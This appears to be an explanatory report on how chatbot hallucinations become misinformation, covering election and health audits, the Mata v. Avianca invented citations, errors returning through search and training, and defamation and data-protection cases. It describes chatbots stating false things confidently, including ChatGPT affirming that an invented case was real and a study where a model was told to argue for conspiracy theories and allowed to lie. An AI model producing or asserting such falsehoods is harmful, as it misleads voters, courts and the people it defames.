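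Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They seem to have checked out of habit more than because an answer looked suspicious, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Participants checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide to its errors, since it made them more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

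Visiting more of these pages had no detectable effect on accuracy, whereas consulting another AI tool was associated with more correct answers. Visiting more pages may not have helped because Yazan and colleagues chose topics on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's false answers from the most common misleading search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm the error. They also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

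How often a chatbot cites sources is not a dependable sign of its accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across all six models, there was no statistically significant relation between citation rate and accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out.

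People hover more readily than they click, so showing the evidence inside the chat might help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees several designs that do this. In one, clicking on a highlighted passage opened a panel with an excerpt from the relevant web page, so a reader could compare the claim with the source without leaving the conversation.

### Ratings, stakes and actions

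Participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of only 10 pence per question for accuracy, and Liao and Sundar's participants rated a single answer from an invented assistant. A patient actually choosing between ginger and chemotherapy might check the answer more carefully or ask a doctor, but might also want it to be true.

The experiments also contained far more errors than most people see in ordinary use. Half of the answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were 37 to 50% of those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Someone whose chatbot is nearly always right has less reason to check its answers and may stop checking altogether. But months of use could also teach people which kinds of questions a chatbot gets wrong. A single session with one answer, or with 40, can't show which of these happens.

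People may rate an answer as credible without acting on it, but some evidence suggests that they do act on bad advice. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and others in which people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted clear evidence and following it harmed them and others.

However, a change in belief does not always change what people write. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Arguing for the theory substantially increased belief in it, but had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards. Arguing against it had a large positive effect on the posts.

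Trying to persuade someone over a whole conversation is very different from getting a date wrong, so we can infer little about ordinary hallucinations from the size of these effects. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief, but an ordinary false answer is usually corrected only if someone notices the mistake.

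## How false answers spread as misinformation

A false answer in a chat window reaches one person. It becomes misinformation if that person repeats it, and it spreads further if someone publishes it and other people or later models find it. Most false answers probably never get that far. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 false answers, and readers believe half of them, repeat a tenth of those they believe, and publish a tenth of those they repeat. Only five would reach the web, but each could mislead many more people than the original answer did.

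These shares are made up because researchers have mostly measured how often chatbots give false answers, not what happens to those answers afterward. There are counts of one kind of published falsehood, the invented citation, but only scattered cases of a published falsehood returning to a chatbot.

### Answers to voters

The largest recent audits are about elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, analysed 2,400 answers from six companies' models. The researchers asked 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Fifteen of the 20 questions covered ordinary matters such as registration and postal voting. Of the English answers to these, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate for other reasons. Meta's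 Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

A further 16% were correct but incomplete. De la Fuente and colleagues leave these out when they estimate that 12% of answers could mislead voters. That estimate seems too low because, by their own definition, someone who followed an incomplete answer could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. However, they chose states with recent rule changes or legal disputes, where errors are more likely than in the country as a whole. In Spanish, 18% of answers were outdated or inaccurate.

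The other five questions about each state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. The models rejected most of these claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time in English. They were better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at stating local rules correctly, perhaps because fact-checkers have written a lot about those falsehoods.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county, a task that depends even more on local detail. The chatbots could search, and many of their errors came from the websites they cited. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name a congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. In the terms used for abstention, coverage was 52% and selective risk 22%, so about 11% of all guides named the wrong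 district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district.

A third test gave a similar error rate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR on the test, in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools in October. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter. Several of the products, such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, are built around web search. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

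Much higher figures usually count other faults as well as factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only 36% contained a factual error.

### Answers about news, rumours and health

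In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by European public broadcasters that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published in October 2025, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The assistants could search the web, so they were not answering closed-book. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, but this includes poor sourcing and missing context. About a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. The EBU reports that the BBC's share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37% in this study.

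Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini on rumours that were already spreading, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It used the companies' programming interfaces and doesn't say whether search was on, although some answers cited web pages. It also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

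Most of the errors concerned fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. In these cases the chatbot endorsed an existing rumour when someone tried to check it. Sometimes a model added a new falsehood. For example, a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn was circulating with a false description. When asked about it, Grok identified it as a city council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a notorious parish council meeting from 2020.

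Full Fact's other project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had more favourable results. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions about British public life every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. The errors were mostly outdated figures, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom that a model presented as applying to all of it.

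In the best-known medical test, which is already out of date, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 (*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, 2026). Experts rated half of the answers as somewhat or highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. But the researchers had designed the questions to push the models towards bad advice. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search, and Grok 2, which came with it, among the versions tested. The overall figure is therefore not an error rate for either closed-book or open-book models.

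Newer models did better in a small test on a wrist injury, reported in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. Eight of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, which searches the web, gave no such answers, and no answer was potentially harmful.

These audits test whole products rather than closed-book answering alone. They are still relevant because people use the whole product, and because search can replace one source of error with another. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its results for ten chatbots, reported by The Decoder, show what happened when the companies added web search and the models stopped declining to answer. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

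| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Headlines reported that the rate of false answers had doubled, but useful answers also became more common. When the models did answer, the share of false answers rose by about a third. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to both web access and companies' decisions to have their models answer more questions, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

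### From a chatbot to a court record

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who got into trouble over his use of ChatGPT in 2023, left an unusually complete record of how a false answer became public. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for earlier cases that would help him argue otherwise. ChatGPT could not search the web, so its answers were closed-book. They included a nonexistent case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a volume and page number, a court and a year.

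The invented cases then reached the court in several steps:

1. On 1 March 2023, Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a brief that relied on them. He had not checked them himself.
2. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases.
3. In April, the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated what looked like extracts from the decisions, and LoDuca filed those too.
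4. In June, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to every real judge whose name ChatGPT had attached to an invented opinion.

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. Both the original answer and this check were closed-book, and such checks often fail. Schwartz later testified that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not realised that it could make up cases.

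The false citation to *Varghese* entered the public record in Mata's lawsuit against Avianca, but it didn't mislead the court. Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look up every case, and legal databases made this easy. The judge dismissed Mata's claim. *Varghese* now appears widely on the web, almost always as an example of a case that does not exist.

Many others have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented material from AI, and it had passed 500 by November 2025. Many of the people involved represented themselves. The list is a minimum, because it includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem and the court mentioned it. Estimating how common such errors are would also require a count of all the filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with a chatbot.

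### Invented references in print

Scientific papers contain invented references too. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of them (roughly 1%). If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 would be invented.

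Chatbots invent references far more often than this. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2. Most authors presumably don't get their references from a chatbot, and some who do will check them. Still, each of those papers had several authors and reviewers who could have caught the invented references. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

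As the conference's organisers pointed out in response, an invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong. But it may mislead someone who cites it without looking for the original, which is an old habit among academics. Google Scholar adds to the risk by creating entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a search can return an article that does not exist.

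Newspapers have also printed chatbots' inventions. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though their listed authors were real. A freelance writer had used a chatbot and not checked the result. Readers soon noticed the invented books. The list was part of an outside company's supplement and also appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer, so one person's failure to check put the same errors in two newspapers.

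The published counts of false answers are unrepresentative because invented books and court cases are easy to look up. If a writer copies a wrong birthday from a chatbot, it looks like any other wrong date, so nobody can tell where it came from. Invented citations are probably a small part of the false answers people publish, and the ones others are most likely to catch.

There is much less evidence about what people repeat in conversation or on social media. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the Post that people will insist something is true because a chatbot told them. That is plausible, but people may not repeat everything they come to believe. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments for a conspiracy theory changed what people believed much more than what they wrote in posts.

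### How errors return to search results

A chatbot can find a published error through a web search and repeat it. The Post found such a case in Burke County, Georgia. A small website, which labels much of its content as AI-generated, listed the county under the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT cited the site and repeated the error in a voter guide. The man who runs the site, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. He has since corrected the page.

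Schaul and Duncan traced other errors to similar sites, and one of the sources that chatbots cited most often was a site made largely with AI tools. This is direct evidence that chatbots repeat errors from AI-written pages, but the Burke County error could have come from the site's owner or his data rather than from a language model.

After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, the website Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, and the name spread widely. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute concluded that the site existed to make money and that part of the false news about the murders was AI-generated. But a program that writes news articles can pick up a false name from a person's post, so the case shows that automated publishing can help a falsehood spread, not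 that a model made up the name.

People also introduce errors at this stage. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, summarised the Post's results under a line that gave "a nearly 48-percent error rate." The 48% were guides that named no district, which is an omission rather than a false answer. A chatbot that searches for the Post's findings could now find the wrong figure.

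Whether an error keeps spreading depends on how many new copies each copy leads to. If each published copy leads on average to r others, the total number of copies is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), as long as r is below 1

If each copy of an error leads to r new copies on average, the error ends up with an average of 1.25 copies when r = 0.2 and five when r = 0.8, counting the original. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until corrections or a lack of interest bring r below 1. There is no good estimate of r for chatbot errors. It is probably low for famous facts, because a search returns many correct pages. For an obscure fact there may be only one or two other pages, so a single false one can dominate the results. Obscure facts are also often the ones a closed-book model is most likely to get wrong.

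Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce (reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

### Errors in training text

Published falsehoods can also return to models through training, which would turn them into closed-book errors. The clearest observed example is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", which appeared when software digitising a 1950s biology article read straight across two columns. A confusion between two Persian words later put the term into several translated papers. In 2025, researchers in Australia gave models the beginning of the original passage. GPT-3 and several later models completed it with the term, but older models such as GPT-2 did not. The researchers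 concluded that the newer models had learned the term from a large collection of web text.

This shows that an error on a few pages can get into the parameters of several companies' models and stay there. But the original error came from a scanner, not a language model. To show the whole loop, someone would have to find a falsehood that a chatbot invented, a person published, and a later model repeats without searching. Distinctive inventions such as the *Varghese* case would be good candidates to trace. So far, most of the evidence about models learning from other models' text comes from simulations.

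In the best-known study of models trained on other models' output, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material, on which models are already weakest, disappeared first. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

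The simulation replaced most or all of the human text in every generation, which no developer would do. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found in the same year that collapse did not occur when they added each generation's text to the original and discarded nothing. Developers also filter their training text. A general loss of quality is different from the spread of a particular false statement, which could happen in a model that is otherwise improving.

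Training text can also include corrections. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that models may answer much better about a false claim when their training text includes articles debunking it. Full Fact's results show that corrections may not reach models quickly. After the charity had published its article on a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, two versions of Gemini still described the picture as real.

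### Reasons to doubt that it matters much

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best general case for scepticism in a 2023 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, since there is already far more false content than anyone reads, most people see little of it because they mainly follow established news sources, and making it easier to produce does not increase demand for it.

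In a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. An article in Lawfare notes that several analyses after the 2024 US election found fears of a wave of AI-driven misinformation largely overblown, and that the falsehoods still came from simple video edits, memes and altered headlines. The article itself argues that the greater danger is what chatbots absorb and repeat.

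The argument about demand fits propaganda better than hallucination. People who read made-up stories about a politician often want to believe them, but someone who asks when voter registration closes wants the right date and gets a wrong one by accident. Many people want such dates, so the number misled depends on how many ask and how often the answer is wrong.

The number of people who ask chatbots about news and elections is uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) describes a Reuters Institute survey of many countries in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year. Among those under 35, 16% did. Estimates for the 2026 US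 election differ widely. Pew found that 8% of voters had asked a chatbot for election information, according to Wilkins, while the Post cites a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look it up. The second figure may include people who read an AI summary above their search results.

Even the lower estimate is large enough to matter. If 8% of voters asked one question each, and 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, about 1% of voters would have received such an answer, or roughly a million people in an election with 100 million voters. Many of them would have ignored it, checked it or been unaffected by it. The 12% figure also comes from states where errors were likely. But a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting even if that person never repeats it.

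A second objection is that people also get false information elsewhere. A 2015 review of medical journals found that roughly a quarter of references did not properly support the statements they were cited for. A chatbot's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate of the sources people would otherwise use.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots, all with web access, and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The summaries that appear above search results left it unchallenged more often than the search engines did.

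The comparison favored the search engines, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. One accurate link among several false ones counted as a success, even though a reader might click on a false one. The chatbots still did better. However, the questions were about propaganda that fact-checkers had already investigated, and 30 questions are too few for precise estimates. The result doesn't show how chatbots, let alone closed-book models, compare with search engines on a question about a local registration deadline.

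Chatbots can also correct false beliefs, so a full account of their effects has to weigh the false beliefs they remove against the ones they create. In 2024, Thomas Costello and others reported in *Science* that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. However, the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and an ordinary user may not ask for a correction.

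### What would decide the matter

The disagreement is about how using a chatbot changes what people believe and pass on, which the audits don't measure. Researchers could estimate this by recruiting people with questions of their own and randomly assigning each person a chatbot without search, a chatbot with search or an ordinary search engine. They would record what each person believed afterwards, and a few weeks later what each had told others, written or done. The questions would have to be ordinary, since tests full of rumours or trick questions exaggerate the errors.

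The medical experiment by Sunnie Kim and others comes closest to testing part of this. People with an AI search engine answered less accurately overall than people without it, which points the opposite way from NPR's result. But the researchers chose the questions, and the experiment ended once people had answered, so it couldn't show what they later repeated.

Such an experiment would also miss false answers that make their way back onto the web. These are rare, but a single published error might do more harm than all the others together. To find them, companies would need to search their logs, which only they have, for distinctive false statements and check whether the same statements later appear on the web.

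### Who has to check

The judge in the Mata case held the lawyers responsible. He had no objection to lawyers using AI, but court rules require them to make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing. Scientific journals similarly hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper. Making users responsible for checking makes sense for citations, which take a minute to look up, but it works less well for a voter, who would have to find the official rules to check the chatbot's answer and could then rely on those rules instead.

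The companies correct many errors only after someone reports them. Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from making voter guides after the Post contacted the company, and the searches that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. Repeating a published audit with the same questions would therefore make the products look better than they are.

If a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person may be able to sue its developer for defamation. A defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact that reaches someone else and damages the person's reputation, and some degree of fault. Telling a single user can count as publication.

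The first major US ruling on AI defamation concerned a closed-book answer. In 2023, Fred Riehl, who edits a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

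In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and Riehl's own doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent and had suffered no damage. The ruling offers little guidance on cases where a reader believes a false answer and acts on it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought such a case against Google, alleging that it lost customers because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

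In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued an interim injunction against xAI because Grok had falsely posted on X that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement, even though many Grok users had presumably read that the chatbot can make mistakes.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be accurate, and people can demand the correction of errors about themselves even if the errors don't damage their reputation. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, because ChatGPT had said he murdered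 two of his sons. The story was invented, but it correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children.

Warnings count for less with European regulators than they did in Georgia. In May 2024, a task force of these regulators wrote that telling users about possible errors is helpful but does not satisfy the requirement of accuracy. It is less clear what a company would have to correct, because a model that never learned someone's birthday has no stored date to change. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data at all, so the right to correction applies to a model's answers and not to its parameters. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board took the view that whether a model stores personal data depends on the model, particularly on how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it.
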